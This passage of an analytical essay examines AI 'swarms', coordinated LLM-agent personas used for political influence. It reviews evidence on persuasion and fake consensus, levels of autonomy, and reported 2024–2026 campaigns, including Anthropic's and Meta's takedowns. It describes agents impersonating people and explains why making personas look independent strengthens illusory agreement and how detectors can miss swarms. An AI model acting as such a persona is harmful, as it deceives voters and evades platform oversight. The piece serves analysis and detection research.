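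This objection applies very well to deepfakes and fake news sites, which somebody has to publish and then promote, but less well to swarms, because personas can do some of the promoting. They can follow people, like one another's posts, join groups, and reply to popular posts to reach the audience those accounts already have. Simon and Altay also concede that AI content could have a stronger impact where little other information is available. That might be true of a council election covered by one local newspaper, though certainly not of a presidential election.

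Still, a swarm can reach only so many people through other accounts' posts and platform recommendations. If a thousand personas reply to one post, they will push most of their own replies out of sight. Real users have to choose to follow a persona, and platforms can stop recommending it. The shortage of views limits a swarm's audience as well as its A/B tests, and most of the campaigns that investigators exposed in 2026 reached few people.

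Storm-1516, a recent Russian campaign, got around the problem in another way. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) discussed the campaign with Linvill and Warren, who had earlier classified the IRA's trolls and had now studied Storm-1516. Its operators invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, and used social media influencers to introduce the stories to communities that would want to believe them. Real people then passed the stories on.

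Linvill and Warren tracked 11 of these stories through words that almost nobody had previously used alongside Zelenskyy's name. One story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery, so they could count the posts on X that mentioned both "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier" before and after it appeared. On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of the posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

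This is a lot of attention for a fabricated story, but posts that debunk the jewellery story also have to mention Cartier, and the number of posts doesn't show how many people read or believed them. The researchers don't claim that the campaign changed beliefs. They think its aim was to change what people talk about, partly because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion.

Storm-1516's stories spread through influencers who already had audiences, so the operation didn't need thousands of slowly cultivated personas. This supports the sceptics' view that distribution is the scarce resource. It also shows that a human-run operation can sometimes obtain that distribution, so operations without swarms can achieve more than the IRA did.

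David Rand, a co-author of the swarm paper, disputes the sceptics' other claim, that people's political views are very hard to change. He was also a senior author of two papers on chatbots and voters, and told Scientific American that their findings challenge this common view. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the experiments covered four countries and that in many cases the chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more. These are large effects for politics. But each participant was already talking to the chatbot, so the experiments measured persuasion only once the chatbot had the voter's attention.

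### The reply from synthetic consensus

The swarm paper's best answer to the sceptics is that a swarm doesn't depend on any one message being persuasive. UBC quotes the paper's authors as saying that "the danger isn't only false content" but also the illusion that everyone agrees. A reader might ignore a single post against a school merger, yet take notice when dozens of parents seem to agree with it. Studies of advertisements can't rule this out, because people don't take many advertisements from one campaign as a sign that many people agree.

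Statistics can show how much such a reader would be misled. Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². Averaging *m* independent estimates reduces the variance to σ² ÷ *m*. If the errors of any two people instead have correlation *ρ*, because they read the same newspaper, say, the average of *n* estimates has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

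Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be as informative as the *n* correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 voices and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10.

| Correlation between voices | 10 voices | 100 voices | 1,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
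| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A swarm that repeats one operator's opinion belongs in the bottom row. No matter how many personas it has, together they provide only as much information as one person, so a reader who takes them for 1,000 independent people overestimates the evidence a thousandfold. The formula covers only random error, but a swarm also adds deliberate bias. If an operator supplies 100 of 1,000 estimates and sets each one 50 points too high, the average rises by 5 points, and collecting more estimates in the same proportions won't reduce that bias.

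The formula also gives a reason to doubt that adding more personas would help a swarm much. Readers know that people online copy one another. If they assume a correlation of 0.1, a hundred voices should convince them nearly as much as a thousand, since the effective numbers are 9.2 and 9.9. The operator would gain more by making the personas look less connected, because at an assumed correlation of 0.01 the effective number for a thousand voices is 91. This fits the swarm paper's emphasis on agreement that seems to bridge political divides. Looking less connected is also a real advantage over bots that paste one slogan. But most readers don't do this calculation, and experiments are needed to find out how they respond to apparent agreement.

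The reply also leaves part of the distribution problem unsolved, because people have to see a false majority for it to work. But the problem is smaller, because the personas need to dominate only the conversation a particular reader follows. In a group with forty regulars, that might take a dozen accounts.

### Experiments on minorities and fake majorities

Schroeder and colleagues say that swarms may "tip norms into action", citing a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli. The experiment resembled the naming game that Baronchelli later ran with AI agents, but used human players. Groups of 20 to 30 people met online in changing pairs, and each pair tried to agree on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began to insist on another. When the planted participants made up about a quarter of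 the group, the rest tended to switch, while smaller minorities generally failed.

If the one-quarter threshold applies at all, a swarm is much better placed to change the norms of small communities than those of a whole country. Ten personas would make up a quarter of a group with 30 real members, so ten thousand could supply a thousand such groups, with 30,000 real people between them. American Twitter had around 51 million users in 2016, so an operator would have needed 17 million accounts to make up a quarter of it, and the IRA had only 3,800.

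Whether it applies is uncertain. A persona that posts ten times as often as everyone else might count for more than one member, which would lower the number of personas needed. But players in the naming game earned money for matching their partners and had no reason to care which name won. A parent who opposes a school merger has reasons that don't disappear when other parents disagree, and can talk to people outside the group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which words a group adopts, such as calling the merger "the closure", than about how its members vote.

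In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested the effect of a fake majority by putting volunteers in a room with several actors who all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The volunteers went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when just one actor gave the right answer. This is a serious difficulty for synthetic consensus, because an open online discussion nearly always has a dissenter. An operator would have to drive the dissenters out or bury their posts, and even then many of the people who conformed might privately keep their own view.

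Fake likes have been easier to study on real sites. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor secretly gave a single positive vote to randomly chosen comments on a news site. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25 per cent higher on average than untouched ones. Other users tended to cancel out fake negative votes. One early like can therefore lead to more, and a swarm could supply many early likes. But the experiment measured how people rated comments, and a reader can upvote a comment without changing their political opinions.

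Other research counts against the swarm paper's claim that citizens "update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence". The paper gives no citation for that sentence, and the preprint made the stronger claim that people go by perceived norms and not evidence. Simon and Altay cite studies of social learning in which people consistently gave more weight to their own beliefs than to what others told them. They also note that repetition makes claims more believable in laboratories, but when researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less. In other experiments, repetition did not increase belief when people distrusted the source.

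That last result partly supports the swarm argument, because a persona is meant to be a source that the reader trusts. A Democrat who rejects a claim from Trump might accept it from what looks like a fellow Democrat in a gardening group. But that trust would be fragile, because once members suspect that some of the group's regulars are AI agents, they have a reason to discount any agreement they see there, including agreement from real people.

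## Which real campaigns fit the definition

Whether anyone has already run a swarm depends partly on the definition, and some of the researchers who wrote the January definition have since revised it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October 2026 paper about Africa by Schroeder, Kunst and 13 co-authors, defines a swarm by five properties that a system can have to different degrees.

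Multiplicity means that several agents or personas are involved, rather than one system that writes everything. Coordination means that they work towards a shared objective. Persistence means that they have a lasting identity, memory, history or role, and adaptation means that they change what they do in response to users, platforms, opponents or events. Collective agency means that the whole system can divide tasks, share information, revise tactics or redirect effort.

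| Property | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | Implied | Several agents or personas |
| Persistence | Lasting identities and memory | Partly lasting identities or roles, with memory optional |
| Coordination | Shared objectives, with varied tone and content | Shared objective |
| Adaptation | In real time | At any speed |
| Human direction | Minimal oversight | Less continuous than in a conventional operation |
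| Platforms | Able to work across several | No requirement |
| Collective agency | No requirement | The system can share out tasks, information or effort |

The October definition is easier to meet than the January one in most respects, but it is stricter about collective agency. A thousand agents that follow one set of instructions and never exchange anything could satisfy the January conditions, but they would have very little collective agency.

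Treating the properties as matters of degree is sensible, because real operations rarely have a property fully or lack it entirely. Anyone counting swarms must then choose a cut-off, and the October paper helps by describing four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | Everything else |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Helps many accounts keep separate identities and post in support of one aim | Direct most of the campaign |
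| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, and coordinates accounts | Supervise less |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate objectives and reassigns tasks | Set the overall aim, at most |

At level 3, agents campaigning against a wind farm might switch from complaining about noise to complaining about house prices. At level 4, they might decide that they first need to get a friendly councillor elected. Level 3 is the most sensible cut-off because it matches the authors' threshold for a "genuine swarm", which is that agents respond to changing conditions and sustain a strategy together. Only level 4 has "swarm" in its name, but the authors call that level speculative.

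### Three invented cases

Suppose an opponent of a school merger writes one complaint, has an LLM paraphrase it 200 times, and schedules one version to be posted from each of 200 accounts over a week. This operation meets part of the January paper's definition because the text varies and nobody has to supervise the posting. But the accounts have no memory and would keep posting complaints even if the council dropped the merger midweek, which makes the operation level 1. It would still get past a detector that looks for copied text, so evading older detectors isn't enough to make an operation a swarm.

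Suppose one woman runs 50 personas with a chatbot. She keeps notes on each persona, reads the replies, decides which ones to answer and pastes in what the chatbot writes. The personas persist, coordinate and adapt, but she makes the decisions, so the campaign is level 2.

The campaign becomes harder to classify if she hands over the work gradually. Software might begin by choosing which replies to answer, later compare how the posts did, and eventually decide which groups to join. At some point she would be supervising a level 3 campaign, but no single change would make it one, and her neighbours would see the same 50 accounts throughout. The operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025, in which Claude decided when 100 personas should like or comment, was somewhere along this path.

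Finally, suppose that 500 parents each use an AI assistant that labels every post as AI-written. The assistants store their users' views, share which arguments the council has already answered, and adjust their approach accordingly. They could reach level 3 without deceiving anyone. The January paper allows for such tools because they disclose that they are AI and impersonate no one.

The October definition excludes this case less clearly. Its central sentence requires only an "influence objective", which any petition has, so the exclusion has to come from the word "malicious" and the authors' remark that swarms are designed for influence operations. Unlike the agents in a swarm, each assistant also acts for a different parent. If each parent approves what their assistant posts, 500 posts against the merger represent the views of 500 people.

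### The 2024 bot farm and GoLaxy

The Russia-linked bot farm of July 2024, which had 968 X accounts, reaches level 2 at most on the evidence Marcus and colleagues gave. That month, The Washington Times (2024) quoted a US intelligence official whose description of AI fits level 1. The official called it a "malign influence accelerant" that helped foreign actors tailor synthetic content more quickly and convincingly.

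GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, looks much more like a swarm operator, at least as leaked internal documents describe it. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reports that the documents suggest GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The legal and security site Lawfare discussed the documents in a podcast, *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), whose summary describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas.

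Leaked documents are good evidence of what a company planned or hoped to sell, but weaker evidence of what it ran. The podcast also covers operations against Hong Kong's protests in 2020. LLM agents like those in the swarm paper almost certainly didn't run these operations, which took place two years before ChatGPT's release.

### The campaigns reported in September 2026

The boldest claims about real campaigns appeared in The New York Times on 18 September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) relied on US officials and security researchers who knew of the efforts. They said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had downloaded Chinese open models, used them to build agents and deployed hundreds of these agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts.

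The officials, who spoke anonymously, said this was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. People familiar with the campaigns described them as crude.

A longer reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), gives some details of the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and shared memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. The reprint gives almost no detail about the Chinese campaign except that the state backed it.

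The Iranian campaign is probably one that Meta had already removed. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, released in August 2026, describes an Iranian network with the same kinds of persona, the same targets and about 79,400 followers. The network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Meta doesn't mention agents, and says only that AI generated "some of" the content.

If the officials and Meta described the same Iranian campaign, it was far smaller on Meta's platforms than "hundreds of agents" suggests, although it may have had other accounts on X and TikTok. The officials may also have had evidence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish. A platform can see what an account does without knowing whether a person or an agent operates it.

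In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, a Meta spokesperson described the network's engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators also sent private messages to politicians and news outlets, proposing to collaborate on content, but nobody accepted. Axios considered the follower count notable but the tactics not especially novel.

The best-documented agent campaign is attributed to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in 2023. According to a US security official, its agents ran thousands of accounts that replied to posts about Israel's coming national elections and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

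IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said the firm was testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, to improve detection. Sellek said it bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, with little success.

Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since the IRA did the same. If the denial is true, there was no malicious intent, but voters discussing a real election were still deceived, because they were reading comments from invented people. Sellek also said that IntelEye bought its accounts rather than having its agents create them, which weakens the claim that agents handled every stage.

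### What the companies found in 2026

Meta reports that every covert influence network it described in August used some generative AI. One Russian network invented analysts and journalists who supposedly worked for a made-up think tank, the "International Burke Institute". It used AI to make their photographs and biographies, as well as videos of them speaking to the camera. Only about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

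Older methods survived alongside the new ones. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, still relied on huge numbers of crude advertisements and built no personas. Another Russian network, some of whose operators had suspected ties to the IRA, still ran Pages that posed as local organisations. One cluster of accounts in a pro-Ukrainian network posted identical stories in quick succession, much as a botnet might have done in 2016.

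The most automated network in the report came from Israel and seems to have worked for several paying clients. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, activists and religious organisations. Clusters of fake accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, which made the main accounts look popular. Meta doesn't name the company behind the network. Its targets included France, Britain and Togo but not Israel, so this was probably not IntelEye's election project.

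Meta sees such networks as a sign that AI is becoming part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Times and The Jerusalem Post quoted this without the last four words, which makes the systems sound more independent than Meta claimed. People can still decide what a system publishes even if each post needs very little human work.

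The two Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report were less automated. One posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, while the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. People asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments and images. The first group described in an internal report how it repeatedly tested topics, formats and audiences. This would be adaptation, but at human speed. OpenAI rated the tariffs campaign Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The company found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity either.

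Anthropic's September report covers nine influence cases, one of which closely resembles the invented scheduler. Someone in rural Bangladesh used a script to prompt Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic describes the operation as running with "minimal human oversight", which is almost exactly the wording of the condition in the January paper. But videos queued that far ahead can't respond to later events, so the operation remains at level 1.

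A French advertising firm used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. A Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and used census and voter data to target all 222 constituencies. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician received.

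The Iranian opposition group's agent came closest to a swarm in some respects, because it had lasting memory and held live conversations. But people still approved the group's work, and the agent's most striking ability was impersonating one real person rather than coordinating many invented ones.

Better automation didn't bring a larger audience. The highest Breakout rating Anthropic gives any of the nine cases, Category Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write scripts and posts for a radio station. It needed no personas, because the station already had listeners. This supports the sceptics' argument that distribution is harder to get than content.

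Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 2026) also describes attackers moving beyond simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. This is a general trend among malicious users of AI, including hackers, so it makes swarms more plausible but is not an example of one.

### The campaigns compared

The levels below are judgements based on published facts, and the companies didn't assign them. A range means the facts fit more than one level.

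| Campaign | Accounts | Autonomy | Adaptation | Reach | Unknown | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia-linked bot farm, 2024 | 968 on X | Some automation | None shown | Not given | Memory, supervision | 1–2 | Marcus and colleagues |
| GoLaxy | Not given | Documents describe automated profiling and personas | Not established | Not given | What it actually ran | 2–3 | Axios, Lawfare |
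| Iranian campaign in the US | 35, if Meta's network is the same | Every stage, officials say | Not described | About 79,400 followers | Memory, human role | 2–3 | Frenkel and colleagues, Meta |
| Chinese agent campaign | Not given | Every stage, officials say | Not described | Not given | Almost everything | 2–3 | Frenkel and colleagues |
| IntelEye | 10,000 bought, about 1,000 working | Agents controlled the accounts | Replied to posts and comments | Little success, the firm says | Memory, true purpose | 2–3 | The Jerusalem Post |
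| Israeli network for hire | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | Automated comments | Comments fitted each post | About 248,000 Instagram followers | How many followers were real | 2 | Meta |
| "International Burke Institute" | 15, plus 9 Pages | AI-made personas | None shown | About 200 followers on each platform | Who ran the personas day to day | 2 | Meta |
| Chinese groups on US technology policy | Not given | People requested the text | One group planned tests | Little engagement (Category One for the tariffs group) | Whether the tests took place | 1–2 | OpenAI |
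| French advertising firm | About 320 on X | Automated articles | Tailored to audiences, no learning shown | Category Two | Who paid | 1–2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 on X | Software managed the accounts | Operators tracked results | Category Two | Real engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Not given | Scripts, minimal oversight | None shown | Category Three | Which channels published it all | 1 | Anthropic |
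| Iranian opposition group | Not given | Agent with memory, human approval | Live conversations | Category Two | Real engagement, central control | 2–3 | Anthropic |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 | One person used Claude with standing instructions | None shown | Category Three | Effect on policy | 1–2 | Anthropic |

No campaign in the table clearly reaches level 3, and nothing suggests that any reaches level 4. The campaigns that might reach level 3 are mostly those with the least published evidence. The evidence is weakest for adaptation, because replying to a comment shows only that a model can read it. To show that a campaign adapted, an investigator would need to see its messages or targets change because of earlier results, and to know that software made the change.

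### Do the September reports contradict the October paper?

According to the October paper's abstract, there is "currently no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. The September story doesn't contradict this, because an agent can handle every stage while a person still steers it. For example, an agent could open accounts, write posts and answer replies for someone who reads the results each evening and rewrites its instructions. The Times' sources spoke of minimal human interaction, which leaves room for this kind of steering.

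The evidence of scale is also weak. An ordinary troll farm could run 35 or so accounts, or even 1,000 working ones. Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese operators weren't widely using agents to create accounts on X, which suggests a few experiments more than a general change. Outsiders can't use anonymous descriptions of campaigns, however well informed, to check what the agents did.

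Some coverage omitted these distinctions. Adelson (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, described the campaigns as fully autonomous and no longer needing a human operator in the background. If accurate, that description would come much closer to contradicting the October paper, but it goes further than the text of the story Adelson was reporting on.

The October statement that no fully autonomous swarm operates at scale is narrower than it may sound. The January definition requires minimal oversight, not full autonomy, and sets no minimum size, so a small, crude swarm could already have appeared without contradicting the statement. The Chinese, Iranian and IntelEye campaigns are the best candidates. They probably had shared objectives and worked across platforms, and they may have had little oversight, but the public evidence doesn't show lasting memory or real-time learning.

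### The November 2026 midterms

In January, Kunst expected swarms to have little effect on the 2026 US midterm elections but thought operators would probably use them in the 2028 presidential election. Events up to early December fit the midterm forecast.

In October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been the most aggressive online around the midterms, with China and Iran also active. America's adversaries were using tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns abroad, but it wasn't clear that they were using the same tactics against the midterms. Using AI to help plan a campaign also falls short of running a swarm.

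One documented incident did not require a swarm. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A voter who asked a chatbot about the story could have received false confirmation from a source with no apparent interest in the race, and that credibility would be hard to achieve even with thousands of personas.

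Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the election results had raised tensions in online political communities but hadn't led to disruptive activity. This is mild evidence against a successful campaign to provoke unrest. It provides little evidence about quieter aims, such as making one candidate seem unpopular in a local group.

Jackson and Hendrix's December conversation with Linvill and Warren also covered X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts. That is more than 50 times as many accounts as the IRA had on Twitter, but even a network that large would be a botnet rather than a swarm if its accounts all pasted the same message.

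The midterms are a weak test of the forecast because "little effect" would be correct if nobody had used a swarm, if someone had used one that failed, or if a swarm had moved a few votes in one district unnoticed. The prediction about 2028 is more informative because it will be correct only if something happens, but it will be hard to check unless somebody catches the operators.

### Why a swarm could go unnoticed

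A successful swarm would look like ordinary people agreeing with one another, so investigators are more likely to find the careless ones. Meta's investigators used behavioural and technical signals to find the networks they removed, so Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works. These removals show that the method catches some AI-assisted networks, but the share is unknown because the report doesn't include the networks Meta missed.

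Different organisations also see different parts of an operation. Anthropic can see someone asking Claude to manage 100 personas, but it can't follow the content once the campaign is live. Meta can see the accounts and their followers, but may not know what software runs them. The companies can help one another, as when information from OpenAI led Meta to the fake think tank. But if the operator runs an open model on private computers, no AI company sees the prompts, and the platform has to rely on the accounts' behaviour alone.

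Government monitoring could fill some of this gap, but it has weakened in the United States. Before the midterms, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and industry was deteriorating. Jackson said in December that the government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. A drop in reports of foreign campaigns could therefore be due to either fewer campaigns or less monitoring.

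How much a lack of detections should reassure anyone depends on how likely investigators were to find a swarm if one existed. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a swarm was active, and *d* the chance that investigators would have found it. If they find nothing, and false alarms never happen, the probability that a swarm was active falls to:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

| Chance of finding a swarm | Probability before looking | Probability after finding nothing |
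|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% |

Failing to detect a swarm is strong evidence that there wasn't one if detectors are good, but very weak evidence if they are poor. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, and it probably varies widely between a conspicuous campaign on X and a slow one in private groups.

Failing to find any swarms is better evidence against there being many than against there being one. If investigators have a 20 per cent chance of finding each swarm, they will miss a single one 80 per cent of the time, but they will miss all of ten independent swarms only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Finding none therefore gives some reason to doubt that swarms are already common, even if detection is fairly poor. This evidence is weaker if the operators use similar software, because a detection flaw that hides one swarm might then hide them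 all.

People could also use the possibility of undetected swarms as an excuse to believe in them whatever the evidence. It is better to measure *d*, for example by hiding simulated campaigns in platform data and counting how many the detectors find, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram messages. Leaks, defectors and court cases can also reveal operations that detectors missed, but they take time. Twitter didn't remove the Jenna Abrams account until late 2017, a year after the election its creators had tried to influence, so a month after the midterms is early to conclude that there were no swarms.
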